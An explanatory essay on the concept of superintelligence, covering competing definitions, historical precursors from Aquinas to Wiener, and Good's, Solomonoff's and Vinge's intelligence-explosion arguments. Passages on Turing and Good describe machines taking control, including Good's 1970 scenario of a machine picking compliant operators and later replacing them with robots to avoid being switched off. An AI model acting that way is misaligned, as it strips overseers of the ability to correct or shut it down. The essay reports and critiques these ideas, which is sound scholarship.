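# Superintelligence: what the concept means, whether it is coherent, and why people want to build it

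## What superintelligence means and which questions it raises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually artificial, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Artificial superintelligence is abbreviated as ASI. Most current definitions derive from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 description of an "ultraintelligent machine" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 and 2014 definitions. Researchers, companies and, more recently, lawmakers use the word, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

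The term "superintelligence" does not cover programs that surpass humans at only one task. Stockfish is a free chess program that its developers describe as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. On the fastest machines it searches more than 500 million positions a second. It is also still improving. In its developers' tests against the previous version, Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. Yet nobody calls it a superintelligence, because it can only play chess and cannot learn to do other things, such as writing a letter or planning a journey.

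*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts AI systems in a grid by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. Stockfish and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists can, are both in the top row for performance, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Artificial superintelligence is in the same row but in the column for general systems, so the two categories differ only in breadth.

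Other authors use other names for systems like Stockfish. *AI as IA* (2025) uses Bostrom's phrase "domain-specific" superintelligence, while *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses "savant" and applies it even to a pocket calculator. "Narrow superhuman system" is plainer and avoids calling a calculator a superintelligence. The 2021 paper also draws imaginary ability profiles across 20 domains for a savant that beats humans in two of them and a superintelligence that beats humans in all but three, so a superintelligence may still have a few gaps.

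*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that a single agent with all the superhuman abilities of existing narrow systems would on average outperform any one person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. But such an agent would still fail at tasks that none of those systems covers. Morris and colleagues therefore require a general system to be able to learn new skills, which a fixed collection of programs could not do, however many it included.

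### The choices in every definition

A definition of superintelligence has to specify what counts as intelligence, which domains it covers, which humans it is compared with, and by what margin it must exceed them. Many definitions specify only one or two of these, which causes much of the later disagreement.

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to reach goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the common features of many expert definitions into an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then built a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which adds up an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. It ranks below a crude program that only keeps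 a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, since that program can exploit easy regularities in almost any environment.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. Chollet also uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and that makes their skill a sign of intelligence. But programmers can give a machine the same skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, in which case the skill isn't evidence of general ability.

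The same machine can count as superintelligent under one of these accounts but not the other. Suppose a system outdid the experts in every field but had needed a million times as much practice as they did. It looks like a superintelligence if we measure goals reached, but it might rank below a schoolchild if we measure learning efficiency. There are other accounts too. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six, including IQ testing, complex problem-solving and predictive ability, and finds limitations in each.

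Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming humans but never defines intelligence, an omission that the blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) criticizes. The omission is probably less damaging than it sounds. A tester can compare scores on a task without a theory of intelligence, just as a timekeeper can establish that one swimmer is faster than another without a theory of swimming. However, the definition still needs a list of tasks on which to make the comparison.

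That list could include every problem there is. *Human ≠ AGI* concluded in 2020 that, on this reading, modern AI was already smarter than any human, because a person can learn only a small subset of domains, whereas a computer can run any algorithm that a person uses, plus many that no person could follow. Legg and Hutter similarly suspected that humans might not score especially well on their measure, since much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs. Few people who fear or hope for superintelligence have this in mind, and most definitions focus on tasks that humans care about. Bostrom's 2014 definition refers to "virtually all domains of interest". Morris and colleagues count non-physical tasks, including learning. OpenAI's 2018 charter used "economically valuable work" as the yardstick for human-level AI, which is easier to measure but, as Morris and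 colleagues point out, may miss abilities such as artistic creativity.

Another question is how many tasks on the list a system must master. Morris and colleagues don't name a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and still short of 100, since individual humans also have uneven abilities and count as generally intelligent. AI systems have so far been more uneven than people, with a "jagged profile" of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a framework of ten cognitive domains on which GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 per cent overall, with strong results in mathematics and general knowledge and poor ones in long-term memory storage. A system with such uneven abilities could meet a definition that requires mastering most tasks but fail one that requires mastering all of them.

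Definitions differ in which humans they use for comparison, from the median person to entire research fields. In Morris and colleagues' grid, the lowest grade that matches most older ideas of human-level AI is the 50th percentile of skilled adults. They would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Superintelligence in their grid means outperforming 100 per cent of humans individually.

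A later group at Google DeepMind, which shares some members with the earlier one, set a far higher standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the human standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable, and in the extreme case humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then letting it do the task.

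The opposite worry is that superintelligence might already exist in the form of large institutions. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, ruled this out. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

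The vaguest part of the definition is how far a superintelligence must exceed humans. Good wrote of a machine that can "far surpass" all human intellectual activities, and Bostrom of one that "greatly exceeds" human performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 described superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This analogy conveys a huge gap but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

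*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to put a number on it. For each family of tasks, the method takes the machine's average quality minus that of a group of human experts (or of the best existing automated system), and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$m = \frac{q_{\text{machine}} - q_{\text{experts}}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the spread of the differences from task to task and *n* is the number of tasks. An *m* of 2 or more, roughly the usual 95 per cent standard in statistics, counts as superhuman, and a superintelligence must reach it in every family. (The scale has further requirements, among them sustained self-improvement.) But *m* measures confidence in a lead, not the size of the lead. A machine that is ahead by 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.1, has an *m* of 0.5 over 25 tasks and fails. Over 400 tasks its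 *m* is 2 and it passes, although its lead is still 0.01 and few people would say that it "greatly exceeds" anyone.

In some tasks, there is no room to outperform humans. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the best conceivable mind could do no better than a careful child. In other tasks, it is unclear what counts as winning. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that "superhuman" has no obvious meaning in games where one player's gain is not another's loss, which include most of negotiation and politics, and concludes that defining it requires some human judgement.

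### AGI, and what intelligence does not include

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in an article on military technology. A superintelligence is also general, but far above the human level. The border between the two is blurry. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current systems already are. Authors also place the border in different spots. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as having the combined ability of large groups of top experts, and superintelligence as going beyond that. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a system that only just met this standard for AGI would probably count as a superintelligence. People who disagree about whether AGI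 leads quickly to superintelligence may therefore be defining the terms differently.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates Good's definition in terms of sets. A machine that surpasses humans in every intellectual domain must have intelligence in every domain, so superintelligent machines are a subset of generally intelligent ones (AGI). Superintelligence in Good's sense is therefore impossible if AGI is impossible, but it might be impossible even if AGI is possible.

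Most definitions of superintelligence leave out consciousness and other properties that readers often attach to the word. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences, and whether it would run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue. Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness from their criteria partly because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for it.

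Knowledge is different from intelligence too. A library contains more facts than any of its readers knows, but it can't use them to solve problems. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not know everything or be able to do everything, because physics and the theory of computation limit what any system can do, including how much it can learn from a given amount of data.

An AI system's power depends on its circumstances as well as its ability. Morris and colleagues separate what a system can do from how much autonomy people give it. A very capable system could in principle remain a tool that only answers questions, though whether it would is a separate issue. Power also doesn't require superintelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* argues that an AI would need superiority in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

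Moral goodness is the easiest property to read into the concept by mistake, because "wise" suggests both clever and good in everyday speech, and Bostrom's 1998 list of superintelligent abilities included "general wisdom". The formal definitions don't include moral goodness. An agent's Legg-Hutter score, for example, rises with its success at whatever the environment rewards, whether kind or cruel. It would take a separate argument about minds to show that a sufficiently intelligent one would discover moral truths and act on them.

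### Three separate questions

Arguments about superintelligence are usually about one of three questions: whether the concept is coherent, whether superintelligence is likely (and if so, when), and why people want to build it. The concept is coherent if its definition describes a possible kind of thing without contradicting itself or changing its meaning halfway through. Answering one of these questions usually does not answer the others.

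Even if superintelligence is a coherent concept, it doesn't follow that anyone will build it, because a coherent concept can describe something that is impossible to build. For example, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is exactly defined, but no computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an end point that real systems could only approach.

Critics of the concept usually say that intelligence is not a single quantity, or that the human level is the wrong reference point. These criticisms are milder than a charge of flat contradiction, which, if true, would mean that superintelligence could never exist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and proposes to measure how fast a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks outside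 the human range. Even if this is right and "superintelligence" is a poor name, engineers could still build machines that outperform people at nearly every job, and most of the practical consequences would follow whatever the machines were called.

Motives are weak evidence about either question. People longed both to fly and to turn lead into gold, and the strength of their longing did not indicate which they would achieve. If the wish for superintelligence turns out to resemble a religious hope, or a bid for money and status, that is a reason to check the claims of the people who have it carefully, but it does not make those claims false.

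The questions are linked in one way, because people who want superintelligence put money and effort into building it, which makes it more likely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Part of that growth comes from people who expect superintelligence and want to build it first, so expecting it can make it more likely, within the limits of what is possible.

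### The main definitions by date

| Year | Author | Term | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities |
| 1997 | Gubrud | AGI | Rivals or surpasses the human brain and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
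| 2007 | Legg and Hutter | Intelligence | Ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments |
| 2010 | Chalmers | AI++, or superintelligence | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest |
| 2019 | Chollet | Intelligence | Efficiency in acquiring new skills |
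| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | ASI | Outperforms 100 per cent of humans on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| 2026 | Genewein and colleagues | ASI | Exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks |

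## Before 1965: superhuman minds in theology, satire and early computing

The idea of a mind far above the human level is at least seven centuries older than Good's 1965 definition. Medieval theologians described minds that understand better than humans do, not just faster. By 1964 several writers had also asked why anyone would find a superior mind or machine attractive, and their answers were mostly unflattering.

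### Aquinas on how angels think

In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas devoted several questions of his *Summa Theologiae* to the knowledge of angels. He described angels as finite, created minds without bodies. Because they have no senses, they cannot learn about the world by observing it, so Aquinas had to explain how they know anything.

Aquinas thought that people reason "discursively", moving from one known truth to the next, because of "the feebleness of their intellectual light". A student who has accepted Euclid's axioms still has to prove the theorems of geometry one by one. An angel, according to Aquinas, sees every conclusion as soon as it sees the principle. Angels know what a logical argument is, but they don't need one to learn anything. An angel that grasps what a lion is also knows at once whatever follows from that nature, while a person has to find out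 the properties of lions one at a time.

In *The Medium of the Angelic Knowledge*, question 55 of the same work, Aquinas ranked minds by how few ideas they need. God knows everything through one, his own essence. The highest angels need a few very general ideas and the lower angels need more, while humans collect theirs piecemeal from the senses. Aquinas saw a trace of this ranking among people, since some can follow a truth only when a teacher explains every detail, while others grasp many things from a few.

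He also raised an objection to his own ranking. General knowledge is usually vaguer, so knowing that something is an animal tells you less than knowing that it is a lion. But angelic ideas are not general in this sense. *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, a modern summary of the doctrine, explains that an angel's idea of the lion covers individual lions as well as their common nature. A rough human comparison is a physicist who explains tides, orbits and falling apples with one law of gravity, though the physicist, unlike the angel, still has to do the calculations.

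This is an early description of a mind that thinks better, rather than just faster, which Bostrom later called "quality superintelligence". A human brain running a million times faster would finish the geometry book sooner, but it would still prove one theorem after another.

Aquinas also held that angels' knowledge has limits. They can predict events only from their causes, as a doctor forecasts the course of an illness, and they cannot foresee chance events. They cannot read thoughts, although they can guess a person's feelings from the pulse better than any doctor can. A superior intellect also does not guarantee a good character. Demons, in his view, are never wrong about the natural properties of things, but their wills have turned away from God.

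Aquinas relied on the Bible, Aristotle, earlier theologians and the premise that higher beings can do whatever lower ones can, only better. Someone who rejects that premise and those authorities has no reason to accept his conclusion that angels exist. Even some who accepted them disagreed with him about the details, such as the Franciscan philosopher Duns Scotus, who thought that angels could reason step by step.

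An angel is also a poor model for a computer. An essay in Public Discourse (2024) stresses that Aquinas's angels do not need to do science at all, so they are not fast scientists. Computers, unlike these angels, work in steps, and *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* argues that this difference is an insurmountable obstacle to likening the two. So Aquinas showed at most that people can describe a mind superior in kind to ours without obvious contradiction.

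### Butler's machines and Bernal's brains

*Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), by the English writer Samuel Butler, presented the superior mind as a machine rather than a heavenly being. Butler, then living in New Zealand, published it as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals, and were evolving much faster than either. Natural selection works slowly, whereas people improve machines on purpose, and each generation of engineers starts from the best designs of the last.

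Butler's evidence was the progress from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time, and from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. The letter is partly a joke. His example of a useless organ inherited from an ancestor is the small bump on the bottom of a tobacco pipe, left over from a rim that once kept the hot bowl off the table.

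From this Butler predicted that humans would become "the inferior race". Engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for people. Humans would then live like horses and dogs, probably in some comfort, because the machines would need them for repairs and reproduction. Butler also mocked the appeal of such beings. His future machines have no jealousy, greed or guilt, and people look up to them as models of self-control, although a steam engine lacks envy only because it has no feelings at all. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

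Better engines are not evidence of better minds, which is an obvious weakness in Butler's argument. The *Great Eastern* was vastly more powerful than a lever but no more intelligent. Butler also admitted that machines could not yet reproduce without people, which made them weak rivals. His argument about dependence holds up better because it doesn't require machines to think. More and more people spent their working lives tending machines that society could no longer do without, though depending on machines such as railways is very different from living under a superior intellect.

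In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the scientist J. D. Bernal wanted humans to become the superior minds themselves. The three enemies in his title are the physical environment, the body and human psychology. He argued that a civilised worker lives mainly by thinking, and he called the limbs parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy. So he imagined moving the brain into a machine that would feed it and connect it to artificial senses and tools. Brains could then link into a joint mind, which would outlive its members by replacing them as they died.

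Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He thought humanity might split in two. Scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would change their bodies and leave for space. The rest might stay on Earth in a "human zoo", managed so well that they would not notice. He based the even chance on a reading of history and on Freud's theories, not on a calculation, though he wrote that psychology was hardly in a better state than physics had been in Aristotle's time.

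It is also unclear why a brain in a machine would think better. It is still a human brain, and people with ordinary bodies could operate the same instruments. The brain evolved with the rest of the body, and disturbing the body can badly affect thought, as a high fever does. Linking brains is the part of the plan that might produce something above the human level, and in 1929 nobody knew how to do it.

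Bernal is more convincing on motives, perhaps because he was suspicious of his own side. In his chapter on the devil, he asked whether scientific ambition is only a substitute for frustrated, more basic desires. If it is, better psychology might leave people content with food, friendship, sex and dancing, and progress would stop. He hoped it would instead free people to live fully human and fully intellectual lives. He also admitted that imagining the bodily changes he proposed disgusted him. And he suspected that even the least religious people wait for some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe without their help. His only evidence for this was his own sense of what people feel, but he was writing as an enthusiast for technology.

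### Turing on souls and on control

By 1950 electronic computers existed, and asking whether a machine could think had become less fanciful. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a list of objections. The first was the theological objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think.

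Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had helped to found computer science, did not accept any of this, but he replied in theological terms anyway. He argued that the objection limits God's power. An almighty God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably one with a brain good enough to make use of it, and could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would not be usurping God's role any more than parents do when they have children, because in both cases people provide a home for a soul that God creates.

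Turing's reply defeats the claim that God could not make a thinking machine. It does not show that God would give a machine a soul, and a believer could hold that God reserves souls for living things. Turing called the reply speculation and said that theological arguments did not impress him much, whatever they supported. He noted that people had once quoted scripture against Galileo.

He also suggested that some people deny machines can think because they dread the consequences. He expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. This is a fair warning about wishful thinking, although an unwelcome conclusion can still be false.

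In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. Once they got started, he thought, they would soon outstrip human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as described in *Erewhon*, the satirical 1872 novel into which Butler had worked his letter.

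Turing gave little reason for the last step, in which machines take control. Machines that think better than people would do that only if they also had the means and a motive, and he did not explain in the talk where either would come from. In another broadcast from 1951, quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

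### Anders and the shame of being born

In a 1956 essay, the German-born philosopher Günther Anders gave the first detailed account of why people might feel inferior to their own machines. He called the feeling "Promethean shame", after Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods for humans and became a symbol of pride in human skill. Anders thought this pride had turned into shame at having been born rather than made, as people compared themselves with the things they had made.

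Anders's main evidence is a diary entry from 1942, when he was living in exile in California. He had visited an exhibition of new machinery with a friend, whom he calls T. When the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his hands because they were clumsy and outdated compared with such precise machines. Engineers had planned every part of the machines for a purpose, whereas T.'s body came from conception and birth, which nobody had designed, and he could not replace it with a better one.

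Anders also thought that people envied mass-produced goods a kind of immortality, because a factory can replace a burnt-out light bulb with an identical one but no one can replace a person that way. He believed the same envy explained the worship of film stars, who exist in thousands of copies. He pointed to military experiments that tested how much strain a body could stand, so that people could be fitted to the machines they operated. He also repeated a story that during the Korean War the American government had taken a decision away from General MacArthur and given it to an "electric brain".

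The idea is better than the examples Anders gives for it. T. may have been bored, tired or impressed, and Anders does not report asking him. People admire film stars for many reasons, and historians attribute MacArthur's defeat to his quarrel with President Truman, not to a computer. The theory is also hard to test. Shame makes people hide what they feel, so if someone denies feeling ashamed of their body in front of a machine, Anders can treat the denial as a symptom of shame. Later psychological readings of the people who build AI are hard to test for the same reason.

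Even if Anders was right about T., the shame could lead in several directions. An ashamed person might try to become more like a machine, as Bernal proposed, or might want to smash it. Neither response is the same as wanting to build a mind better than one's own. Anders was writing mainly about factories, broadcasting and the atomic bomb. His related idea of a "Promethean gap", discussed in Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, is that people can now produce far more than they can imagine or feel responsible for. It describes the makers of hydrogen bombs better than someone who feels ashamed before a machine. His American publisher now advertises him as "eerily predictive of current debates", but *Against the Current* (2026) cautions that his life and thought are distant from the present as well as familiar.

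### Wiener, the golem and the gadget worshipper

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he used religious stories to think about machines, partly to break what he saw as a taboo among scientists against comparing religion with machines. A golem, in Jewish legend, is a figure that a person shapes from clay and brings to life by magic. In the most famous version, a rabbi in Prague makes one to protect his community, and in many tellings it gets out of control. Penguin Random House's description of *God & Golem, Inc* (1966) calls the golem an "embryo Adam", shapeless and not fully created. Wiener considered the machine the golem's modern counterpart.

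The comparison rests on two powers that people had once reserved for God and living things. Machines could learn, as Arthur Samuel's draughts program showed when it learned to beat Samuel himself. Wiener connected this to the old religious puzzle of whether God can have a real contest with the devil if God made him. Samuel's program suggested that a creator can play a serious game against something it created and lose. Machines could also make other machines "in their own image", by which Wiener meant copies that work like the original rather than merely looking like it.

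He compared treating such machines as magic, and using that magic for private profit or nuclear war, to the sin of sorcery. He did not think that building them was a sin in itself. He warned that magic does exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. A machine given a badly chosen goal could pursue it just as literally, and might act too fast for anyone to correct it.

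Wiener called people who admire machines for lacking human limitations "gadget worshippers". Speed and accuracy were part of the attraction, but he thought many gadget worshippers also loved power and preferred machines as subordinates because people are unpredictable and argue. He suspected they also wanted to escape blame for terrible decisions by leaving them to a device that seems objective. His examples of avoiding blame were castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat, firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks, and Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who said at his trial that he had only followed orders. Wiener told people who hoped for an easy life among robot slaves that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

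Firing squads and castaways show that people like to spread blame, but not that this is why anyone builds or uses a computer, and Wiener conceded that the motive is hard to prove in a particular case. A defender of the gadget lover would say that people let machines do sums because machines make fewer mistakes, a practical reason unrelated to worship. If a human expert does better than the machine, someone who wants accuracy should drop the machine and someone who wants to avoid blame should keep it, but Wiener did not make that comparison.

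## 1965 to 1993: the ultraintelligent machine and the singularity

While Wiener was warning against gadget worship, the British statistician I. J. Good was arguing that people needed a machine cleverer than themselves. Good had worked on German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two had discussed intelligent machines there. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Writers on superintelligence still start from another argument in the article.

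### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
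4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps follow more or less from the definition. Step 4 needs further argument, because a machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to design anything better than itself. It could already be close to the limit of what is possible.

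Good also assumed, without saying so, that each improvement would be no harder than the last. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and the second scores 110. If the machines make the easiest improvements first, each later gain might be half the one before: 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. Each machine would be better than the last, but none would reach 120.

Another gap is that Good compared the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of engineers work on a new computer, so a machine could outdo the cleverest of them and still be slower than the whole industry. Building a better machine also takes factories, materials and experiments, not just thought. Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument is more explicit about its premises.

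Good had considered some of these problems in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He discussed a possible "ceiling" that would limit machines to translation, looking things up and writing uninspired music, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as some large companies do. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He left these doubts out of the famous 1965 paragraph, where he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

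The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden objected on more practical grounds. He saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people could make human brains more easily "by the usual method". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes Good's reply that a machine with ordinary human abilities would indeed be uneconomical, but that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Good had explained in 1962 why he expected the last step to be cheap. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times more, but one like the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. This is plausible as far as Newton, whose brain was much like other people's, but Good had no example of a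 mind beyond Newton's from which to estimate the cost of going further.

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. These errors don't undermine his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

### Survival, docility and a change of mind

Good hoped that the machines would solve the problems they caused, along with those "created by microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good had war, pollution and the nuclear arms race in mind, and Good himself later connected his opening sentence with the Cold War. Barrat also guesses that Good got the idea that a machine could save the world from Bletchley Park, where computing machines had helped to defeat Germany.

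In 1962, Good proposed a peace plan of sorts, in which the United Nations would control a single machine. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which might lead to world government. He was at least half joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"), and he didn't explain why machines built by rival governments would agree more easily than the governments did.

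Rivalry could also be the reason for building the machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes a writer named Cade, who predicted in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the world, and concluded that someone would therefore build one sooner or later. On Cade's account, governments might build a superior mind that none of them wanted, because each feared that another would do it first.

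Good's condition that the machine be "docile" enough to explain how to control it looks circular. People could trust the explanation only if the machine were already honest and cooperative, which is most of what they would want control to ensure. Good took a similar approach to ethics in 1982. Philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, so he suggested that people might have to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers.

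He did not think control would be easy. In a passage from 1970 that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) also proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

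By 1998 Good had become much more pessimistic. Barrat reports that Good wrote a biographical note when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. According to the note, he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good's death.

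In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already described an "explosion" that could lead either to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". Barrat calls Good's later change of mind a U-turn, but Good changed only his view of which outcome to expect.

### Solomonoff's runaway equations

Good did not calculate how fast an explosion would be. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, imagined machines about as capable as human computer scientists. The machines would help with the research that makes computers cheaper, and cheaper computers would let the same budget buy more machines. He wrote this loop as two equations:

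$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machines, and Solomonoff chose *A* (about 0.173) so that a community of the original size doubles *x* every four years, roughly the pace he saw in 1985. The first equation adds to the community whatever the money buys. Under the second, a community twice as large makes *x* double in two years instead of four. Together they give

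$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A\,(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its square becomes infinite at a definite time. Money at compound interest gets very large but always remains finite, because it grows in proportion to its current amount.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then but only $100 million in 2025. If people spent $10 million a year from 2025, *c* would become infinite after about 11 years, or around 2036. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to about 21. All of this required a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years to find.

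He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and compared the effect to getting a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in a single year.

Even the hundredfold claim is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the part of the curve where his own warning applies most. In his equations, *c* takes about five years to double and almost ten to reach 10. It reaches 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then a dollar has to buy more than 8,000 times as much computing as at the start, with the last hundredfold improvement coming in about a year.

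Solomonoff also identified the assumption most likely to fail, which was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Costs had fallen because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

### Infinitely many generations in two years

A simpler example, which is not Solomonoff's, shows how endless improvement could fit into a short time. Suppose the first generation of machines takes one year to design and build the second, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. After *n* generations the total time in years is

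$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} = 2 - \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

The total gets closer and closer to two years but never reaches it, so infinitely many generations fit into the first two years.

No physical process could keep to this schedule to the end, because designing and building anything takes some time. The tenth generation would have about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. The 61st would have to finish in less time than light takes to travel one centimetre, which is too short for a signal to cross a typical computer chip. Real machines would fall behind long before that, since a factory takes weeks to make a chip. Software changes can be much faster, but someone or something still has to test them.

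The schedule doesn't specify how much better each generation is than the last. If each one doubled its predecessor's ability, twenty generations would bring a millionfold improvement, which could be called an "explosion" even if the process stopped there. If the gains shrank as in the earlier example, ability would not reach 120 even after infinitely many generations.

### Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity

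The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised another name for the explosion, "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge thought such intelligence could come from computers, from networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the brain.

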